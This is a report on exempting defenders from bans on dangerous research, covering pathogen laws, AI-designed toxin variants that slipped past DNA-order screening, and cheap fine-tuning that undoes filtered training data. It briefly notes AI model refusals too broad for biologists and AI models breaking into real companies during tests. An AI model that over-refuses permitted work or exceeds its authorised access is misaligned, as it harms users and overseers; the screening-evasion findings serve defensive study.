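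OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The credits could help maintainers who cannot afford heavy use of a model, but OpenAI wants teams with a proven record, which favours those already well known. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large open model when the commercial ones refused. A small hospital or a lone maintainer may have neither, and would depend much more on whether an AI company had approved them beforehand.

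## Limits on dangerous pathogen research

Biologists have worked under a ban on dangerous capabilities for half a century. Governments first tried to distinguish vaccine makers from weapon makers by purpose. Later they began vetting people and laboratories, and more recently the United States stopped funding certain experiments.

### A treaty that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, so a state may hold live anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no fixed limit on the amount, unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which caps stocks of the most dangerous chemicals. It also gives inspectors no right to visit a laboratory and check what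 its stocks are for.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

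American defensive work later drew suspicion too. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live germs to learn how the weapon would perform. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could build one. It also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

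The vaccine test fits the treaty's protective purpose well. The bomb is harder to justify, because the exception for peaceful purposes covers germs and toxins but not weapons. A separate clause bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, so the United States had to argue that a model bomb built to study a threat was not designed for hostile use. That is a reasonable argument, but although the treaty allows a lot of defensive research, it gives governments no way to prove that their work is defensive. The projects were also secret, so another government that discovered one could not easily have told it from the start of a weapons programme.

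### Registration and background checks

American law once barely regulated the possession of human pathogens. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, explains that no law stopped Harris from acquiring them. He eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

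In 1996, Congress ordered a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories had to register if they shipped or received these agents, but not if they only possessed them. When someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, the FBI could not get a complete list of laboratories that held the bacterium.

Two further laws closed that gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity not "reasonably justified by a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". This test is close to the treaty's but applies to individuals. The Act also bars certain "restricted persons" from possessing select agents at all, including people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries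 that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism.

The second law, passed in 2002, requires prior authorisation. A laboratory has to register before it may possess a select agent, and it must send the government the names and fingerprints of staff who need access to the agent, for a background check. Officials can inspect the premises. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

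Such checks would probably have stopped Harris, but they offer less protection against an insider. Investigators concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory. The government later imposed stricter rules for the 13 most dangerous agents, including three physical barriers and ongoing assessments of the people who handle them.

Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. This is encouraging, though nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without the rules. A person with some training can also collect many of the listed organisms from nature, which no registration scheme can prevent.

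### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

Scientists feared the new rules from the start. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes fear among prominent researchers after the first prosecutions, and Morse writes that more than one well-known scientist publicly gave up work on select agents. Some curators reportedly destroyed their collections rather than register them, but there is no reliable count of the losses.

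Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for wider effects by analysing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent. If research on *Klebsiella* changed in the same way, something other than the select agent rules was probably responsible.

The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002. More institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field. But funding grew faster than the number of papers, so each paper cost more. The table uses the study's figures as reported by Morse.

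| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the select agent rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a cost increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

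Even these smaller figures probably overstate how much the rules hindered research. Congress greatly increased funding after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories and staff cost money before they produce any papers. The study also did not account for the type of research. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-security laboratory costs far more than studying bacteria in a dish, and may produce only one paper. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has some reason to defend them, but this objection is sound.

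The evidence on people and partnerships is also mixed. Authors left select agent research faster than *Klebsiella* research, although some may have been graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. American scientists published more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues than before. Their foreign collaborations on anthrax shrank only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, so restrictions on handling those bacteria are an unlikely cause.

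Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that the rules required scientists to record precise volumes even when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Some scientists said their work took twice as long. Others spent research money on guards, walls and security cameras.

Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, described delays in defensive research. In 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month, but new staff later waited six to nine months to start training. Her team had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The sample was in Germany, and foreign laboratories had become reluctant to share viruses as their own countries adopted similar laws. The Army adds its own restrictions, so the select agent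 rules were only part of the problem.

In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators nevertheless agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Researchers' main complaints in an earlier survey were about money, paperwork and the tedium of counting samples. The government could reduce these problems without giving more people access to the agents.

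### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding

The select agent rules control who may handle a pathogen but leave approved scientists fairly free to decide what to do with it. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Work like this is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as greater virulence or easier transmission.

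According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams had a defensive aim, which was to find genetic markers of transmission that health authorities could watch for in wild viruses. A US advisory board feared that publishing the details would help someone build a weapon, and asked the teams to wait. In early 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

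On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function projects. The pause covered research reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the air. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of US medical research, explains in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that scientists could still study naturally occurring viruses unless they expected their tests to make a virus more dangerous.

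Even this fairly narrow wording could cover vaccine research. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so a laboratory may want to adapt the virus to mice before testing a vaccine on them. The adapted virus would be more harmful to a mammal, even if it posed no greater danger to people.

The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that necessity alone was not enough, since the project also had to be urgent. A vaccine against a disease that is causing few infections may be necessary, but it is hard to call urgent until an outbreak has begun.

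HHS, the federal health department, wrote that NIH initially identified 18 affected projects. Discover later gave the total as 21. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that NIH allowed some of the MERS and flu studies to restart by late December 2014, about ten weeks after the pause began. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it started, and Discover reported that some influenza and MERS work was still on hold at that point.

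The government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects, described in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The early exemptions show that officials could release some work quickly when they judged it urgent. The remaining projects were delayed mostly because the government was slow to decide on permanent rules.

### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis projects

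The same problem soon returned on a larger scale. Universities had prepared for a broader review policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped the policy and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted, it was unclear whether the older rules still applied.

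The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) warns that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality". It defines this research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and adds a list of seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment, evasion of detection and the ability to infect new hosts. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, but this definition could apply to any pathogen.

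In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend it elsewhere. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause every project on it. The White House science office would help make the final decision later.

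NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Some of the others concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Critics objected that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

Tuberculosis probably came under the definition because researchers study how the bacteria become resistant to drugs. A resistant strain that escaped would be harder to treat, but resistant strains already circulate among patients. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and doctors need to know which mutations cause resistance to choose a drug that will work. Pausing every project that might meet the definition was a cautious way to begin, but it made little sense to leave the tuberculosis work suspended for over a year without deciding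 whether it was dangerous.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks any of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the outcome "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Research that only might produce such an outcome can get funding after a new independent board reviews it.

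The table compares the 2014 pause with the new policy.

| Research | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a natural flu virus from a patient | Could get funding | Can get funding |
| Making bird flu spread between mammals to find warning signs | No funding unless urgent | No funding if the consequences could be serious |
| Studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug | Could get funding | Needs review, and may be ineligible |
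| The same bird flu experiment with private money | Outside the pause | Outside the ban, but a university with federal funding must report it |

The policy states that it does not prohibit developing "medical countermeasures", such as vaccines and drugs. However, the only guidance on applying this to a risky experiment is an instruction in a footnote to weigh the benefit of countermeasures against the harm. Suppose a team wants to learn which mutations would let a virus escape a new vaccine. The work could improve the vaccine, but it might also produce a virus that defeats it. The policy does not make clear whether a large enough benefit would take the experiment out of the banned category or whether the team would have to redesign it.

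The review board's role makes the second reading more likely. The board must make sure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous research, and each team has to submit a plan for changing its experiments to avoid the banned outcomes. In a public health emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials can ask the board to finish within 30 days instead of the usual 90. Unlike the 2014 exemption, this faster review does not let an agency fund research it would otherwise have to refuse.

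Scientists must also declare in writing whether their project falls under the policy. A team that fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose its funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. A scientist who is unsure can request a review, and accept more paperwork and delay, or choose a safer subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Nothing in the text suggests that intention, but the policy gives cautious universities good reason to avoid borderline work.

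Private companies with no federal funding can still carry out the banned experiments. According to the policy, stopping them would require a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work, including designing proteins with AI, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

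The suspended projects had not gone through the new system by late November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept them on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The policy called for agency guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, but elsewhere gave agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, showed no guidance from NIH a week after the earlier deadline.

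### Whether the riskiest experiments help defenders

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that scientists should learn how a virus could evolve before it does so in nature. If they know which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals, they can look for them in samples from farms and decide which strains to make vaccines against first. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down the broad categories of research in the new policy would "impede our ability" to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invested in safer laboratories and better training.

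Some restrictions now apply to surveillance. In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that this conflicts with the network's purpose (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026). Collecting animal viruses can be dangerous because a worker could catch one, but it does not involve making a virus more dangerous.

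Critics doubt that the riskiest experiments have contributed much to defence. Fifty-six scientists wrote to the president of the European Commission in 2013, asking for a formal comparison of the risks and benefits. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes their argument that there was "little evidence" that the research provided critical information for evaluating drugs. They thought only clinical trials could show whether an antiviral drug worked, and a new one would take years to reach patients anyway. The argument that the research helps surveillance is also weak, because a mutation that helps one strain to spread may have a different effect in another.

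Critics also point out that a small risk of escape adds up. Suppose ten laboratories run such experiments for 20 years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting a virus out. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If one escape in 20 started a pandemic, the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic would be about 1%. If that pandemic would kill ten million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and the experiments would have to save at least that many to be worthwhile.

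These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the true ones. But accidents do happen in approved laboratories. According to Morse, American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010. A report can concern an exposure inside the laboratory, so it doesn't mean a pathogen reached the public. Scientists and officials still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory or from animals, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on the answer.

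The critics have the better case on experiments that make a respiratory virus spread more easily between mammals. The possible harm is enormous, and supporters have not shown that the results led to a vaccine or an early warning that defenders could not have had otherwise. That argument is much weaker for a rule covering every pathogen. The new policy has so far been too strict for the suspended tuberculosis projects. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight of the riskiest work, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

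## AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders

Under the July 2026 policy, American scientists can still redesign a toxin on a computer without losing their funding. The design is harmless until someone makes the protein, and the usual first step is to order the DNA for it from a synthesis company. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI-designed toxins could pass the companies' checks. To help fix the checks, they had to produce tens of thousands of such designs themselves.

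### How companies check an order

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that DNA companies usually make. Their software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and any close match goes to further review. They also check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

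Screening DNA orders was largely voluntary in the United States for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes a 2006 case in which a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting. In 2024, the government made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen their orders.

Software that looks for close matches may miss a toxin designed with AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines the shape into which the chain folds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Amino acids come in 20 kinds, and a typical chain has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20^300 possible chains, or about 10^390. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, and no database could list them all. AI design tools can now propose a chain that differs greatly from a natural toxin but may still work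 like one.

### The Microsoft study

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used open-source AI tools to produce thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin. They asked the DNA company Twist Bioscience to test whether its screening would catch these variants. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the variants went undetected at both Twist and another large producer, Integrated DNA Technologies.

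The team then expanded the test to 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports a total of roughly 76,000 variants. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, and Wittmann said some tools caught barely any of the most worrying designs. After the developers corrected their software, the tools missed about 3% of variants.

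Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so the study could not show how many would have been toxic. The researchers used software to predict each variant's shape, then scored how realistic the prediction was and how closely it resembled the original protein. They treated variants that scored high on both as the most likely to work.

A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many would have failed. The team redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it stayed active and escaped screening. This proxy test is more convincing than the one with children in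 glasses, because the design tools work the same way on harmful and harmless proteins. But some toxins may tolerate changes better than the proteins the team chose, and design tools have improved since.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, checked whether the corrected software could recognise short stretches of the redesigned genes. They tested four providers' tools on about 700,000 pieces from dangerous designs and 170,000 from harmless ones. To score the tools, they used a measure that penalises both missed threats and false alarms:

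(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences the tool classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed threats. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Suppose a tool checks 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences. If it catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 of the harmless ones, it scores 0.8. If it catches the same 90 but wrongly flags 40, it scores about 0.52.

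On stretches of 50 DNA letters, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. Two providers' tools did well without changes. A third provider's tool missed too many threats and a fourth's raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, so false alarms mostly delay legitimate research.

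### Warning the companies first

Horvitz's team handled the discovery as security researchers handle a software flaw. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. In about July 2024, the team disclosed the flaw to members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, and told them where to get the corrected software. A preprint followed in December 2024, and the full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

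According to Wittmann, the major screening tools had a first fix within two weeks, but the team then spent 18 months to two years working out how to release the findings responsibly. Officials and experts gave the team contradictory advice. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, advised the team at the original workshop not to distribute its paper. Others urged full disclosure so that scientists could build on the work.

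### Which rules would have forbidden the study

Existing rules did little to hinder the team. The Biological Weapons Convention and the US law on possessing toxins both allow protective work, and the team never possessed a redesigned toxin. The DNA companies had agreed to the test. The design tools were open source, so no AI company could refuse the team's requests or close its account, as the provider of a commercial chatbot might have done.

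Making the toxins would have been legally riskier, especially under the 2026 policy, which includes evasion of detection among its seven listed outcomes. The officials who wrote it may have been thinking of medical tests rather than DNA screening, but a university that wanted to make working toxins to test the screening would probably need a ruling first.

A ban on software "capable of" designing toxins, like the strictest draft in the voice-cloning example, would have stopped the project at the start. A ban on possessing such designs would have done the same if it had no exemption for research. The companies would have kept using screening software with a serious flaw until somebody else found it.

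### Who may see the data

Peer reviewers at *Science* wanted some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. The journal accepted a compromise in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the data and an expert committee decides who gets access. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and sign an agreement with a confidentiality clause.

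The sensitive material falls into three categories: the altered protein sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code that produced the sequences. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people who belong to a recognisable institution and have a reason for access should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives reasons for every rejection and invites the applicant to respond.

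Microsoft endowed the scheme so that it could continue indefinitely. It also arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, and for the release of data once it is no longer dangerous. These are sensible protections, but IBBIS is not entirely independent of the research. Alexanian, who works for IBBIS, co-wrote both screening studies, so a critic who wants to check the results has to apply to an author's employer. Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people have applied, how many got access or how long decisions take.

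### Viruses left out of AI models

Some developers try to prevent misuse by leaving data on dangerous biology out of a model's training set. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion pairs of DNA letters. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, and released the model for anyone to download.

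The exclusion had the intended effect. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that it produced only random DNA when asked for viruses that infect humans. But the model also became poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, and such predictions are useful for designing vaccines and interpreting new variants.

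The effect was also partly reversible. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that several of them trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, which made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This did not show how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

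Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, answered that question for a different type of model. They trained models of several sizes on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. They used each model to rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement.

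From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full training data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were excluded. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The exclusion therefore removed much of the benefit of a larger model for viral proteins, but almost none for other proteins.

However, most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. An exclusion meant to prevent pandemics is much less reassuring if it barely affects predictions about flu.

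Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost only $47 to $79, although retraining also required the data and some expertise. At that price, the exclusion will not stop skilled attackers or skilled vaccine laboratories. It mostly affects people who cannot retrain a model, including many ordinary biologists.

### Restricting the most hazardous new data

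If anyone with the right data can restore a model's abilities, governments could restrict the data instead. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would apply only to newly created data.

| Level | Examples of new data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose activity the provider logs and monitors |
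| 2 | Measurements of which species an animal virus can infect | People with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread or resist drugs | People with approval for their intended use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous | People who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure research environment, sending their code to the data and taking away only results that had passed a safety check. A vaccine laboratory could train a model there to predict which flu mutations escape antibodies, but it might have to leave the trained model in the environment and return whenever it needed new predictions. This would protect the data well, but the laboratory would have to pay the environment's fees and rely on its computers and staff.

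Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They point out that committees controlling access to human genetic data at NIH can take months to decide, and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to challenge the decisions. The rules would cover privately funded scientists too, unlike the US limits on pathogen research.

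Surveillance is harder to accommodate, because laboratories that track outbreaks are constantly producing new viral genomes, which belong at level 1. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But sharing genomes is most useful before anyone knows whether an outbreak will become significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the first weeks of the pandemic. An automatic exemption for new genomes from patients would be safer than waiting for officials to declare an outbreak.

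The levels also fit the Microsoft study badly. All the restricted categories concern viruses, so the altered toxins that make up most of the study's proteins would be at level 0, open to anyone. Yet IBBIS requires people to apply for access to them. Jaime Yassif, of the security nonprofit NTI, says how broad such controls need to be is an open question.

The proposal also depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' uncertain assumption that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for building dangerous models. They acknowledge that several models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. Scientists have already published many of those sequences, and the proposal would not withdraw them.

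### When biologists meet a refusal

Biologists who use commercial or hosted models face restrictions on what they can ask. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not accept certain viral proteins. Biohub, which offers biological AI models online, requires researchers to apply before using restricted keywords or sequences, and its *Request for Research Access* form says a review may take up to 30 days. That delay may be acceptable for a planned project but not for a laboratory trying to identify the cause of an outbreak.

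Developers of general-purpose models have similar schemes. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can request fewer restrictions on OpenAI's main models by describing themselves and their planned work. OpenAI offers access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology, through a separate process. Anthropic also lets biomedical organisations apply for access to Mythos.

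There is little evidence on how often these systems refuse legitimate questions. Anthropic admitted that people found Fable 5's safeguards too broad and later blocked fewer biology requests, which shows that the problem was real. But no company appears to publish a refusal rate for biologists, and there is no well-documented medical case like the refusals Hugging Face met while investigating its break-in.

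### Whether a few institutions should do the dangerous work

Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond sequence similarity* that screening software will eventually have to predict what a protein does instead of looking for known sequences. Training this software requires a collection of altered proteins that remain dangerous, which a thief could use to design a weapon. Abel and colleagues therefore want secure institutions to hold the data and train the software. DNA companies would receive only the finished software, so they could check orders without seeing the dangerous examples.

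That is a good way to limit leaks, but a small group may overlook problems that outsiders would notice. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, point out that the relevant experts work in hospitals, universities, public health laboratories and DNA companies around the world. They want access to depend on a person's role and competence, not on prestige or government connections. The Microsoft study supports their view, because a software company found the flaw while preparing an example for a workshop.

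Defensive work is already scarce. Alexanian said that dozens of interesting papers on AI and biology appear every week, but only one or two a year apply AI to biosecurity. Diggans would like someone to repeat the Microsoft study every six months, since the design tools it used were two years old when it was published. A few approved institutions might manage that, but only if they had the staff and wanted to keep publishing results that embarrass the companies they work with.

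The case for restricting access is much stronger for some designs than for others. Abel and colleagues suggest starting with well-known toxins, whose biology is already published, and using harmless substitutes where possible. Universities could do much of that work under ordinary safeguards. Data on how to make a virus spread more easily should be available to far fewer people, because a virus can start a pandemic, whereas a toxin harms only the people exposed to it.

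## Exemption designs compared

Anyone who exempts defenders from a ban must decide how many people to let through and who will check them. The cases so far show four designs: a purpose defence, prior authorisation, a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges, and a company's promise not to sue. Controls on older weapons add two more. The chemical weapons treaty limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals defenders may make, and the US government itself tests AI models for nuclear secrets.

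### Judging defenders afterwards or in advance

A purpose defence lets anyone start work immediately and leaves a court to judge their aim if prosecutors bring charges. It suits work that many people do, where one liar can cause only limited damage and honest people can easily show what they were doing. Penetration testing is a good example, because a contract with the network's owner proves the tester's purpose.

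It helps cautious institutions much less, because a university lawyer who fears a trial can forbid the project. Impostors can also prepare a cover story, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a weapons programme inside an organisation that made vaccines.

Lawmakers can reduce researchers' fear of prosecution by writing the ban so that it excludes work done for defensive purposes. Since the 2017 Wassenaar change, the export controls on intrusion software have not covered technical information that researchers share to get a flaw fixed, so they do not need a legal defence under these controls for sharing it.

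Prior authorisation requires researchers to get approval before they start work. It is best for material that causes harm merely by existing, such as abuse images, or that could kill thousands of people if it escaped. The most established example is the American registration of laboratories that hold anthrax. AI companies run a private version called trusted access.

The most common problem with exemptions that require approval is delay. The British testing defence had no approved testers a year after the government announced it, and under the 2014 pause on virus research, an agency could exempt a project only if it was urgent. The approving body may also favour partners it is comfortable with. Kale and colleagues, who want vetted institutions to test image models for CSAM, warn that such access would need careful governance to prevent misuse and leaks. Vetting people also does not make their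 work safe. The AI models that broke into real companies in 2026 belonged to developers who were running legitimate tests.

### Promises not to charge or sue

Prosecutors can issue a non-prosecution policy without new legislation, so it is a useful stopgap for conduct that is common and mostly harmless, such as probing software for flaws. It is a weak basis for more serious conduct because a later administration can withdraw it, as is true of the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. Few executives would let employees generate illegal images on the strength of such a policy.

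A contractual safe harbour works best when the main obstacle is a company's own terms of service. The company promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, and this protection can begin the day it publishes the promise. But the promise covers only the company's own systems, and the company cannot waive the criminal law.

The companies that most need testing may never make the promise. Many "nudifying" services profit from the ability that researchers want to expose, and Mai and colleagues warn that reporting a finding to such a service would help it evade detection instead of getting the problem fixed. Computer security has emergency response teams that pass reports between researchers and companies, but no equivalent exists for the misuse of generative AI.

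### A cap on nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries make small amounts of the chemicals for protection. Laboratories may need the real substance to test gas masks, antidotes or detectors. The treaty text published by India's National Authority for the CWC limits protective purposes to those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

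The strictest rules apply to the chemicals on a list called Schedule 1. These are substances that countries have developed or used as weapons and that have little other use. The treaty caps each country's total stock and also restricts where people may make them. The main site is a "single small-scale facility", which the country's government must approve. The treaty text on the website of FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, sets out what other sites may do:

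| Purpose | Where, outside the main facility | Amount per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | One approved facility | Up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Approved facilities | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Any laboratory | Less than 100 g | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most two facilities in each country to make nerve agents for protective purposes. A university chemist could make 50 grams of a nerve agent for medical research without any declaration, but could not make a milligram in the same laboratory to calibrate a detector. The negotiators presumably saw protective work as the most likely cover for a weapons programme, since armies do much of it.

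Inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. According to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), they check that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities comply with the treaty. This is a large advantage over the treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Chemicals can also be weighed, so an inspector who finds too much in a store does not have to guess what the chemists intended. The cap limits the danger, but ten kilograms of nerve agent could still kill a great many people.

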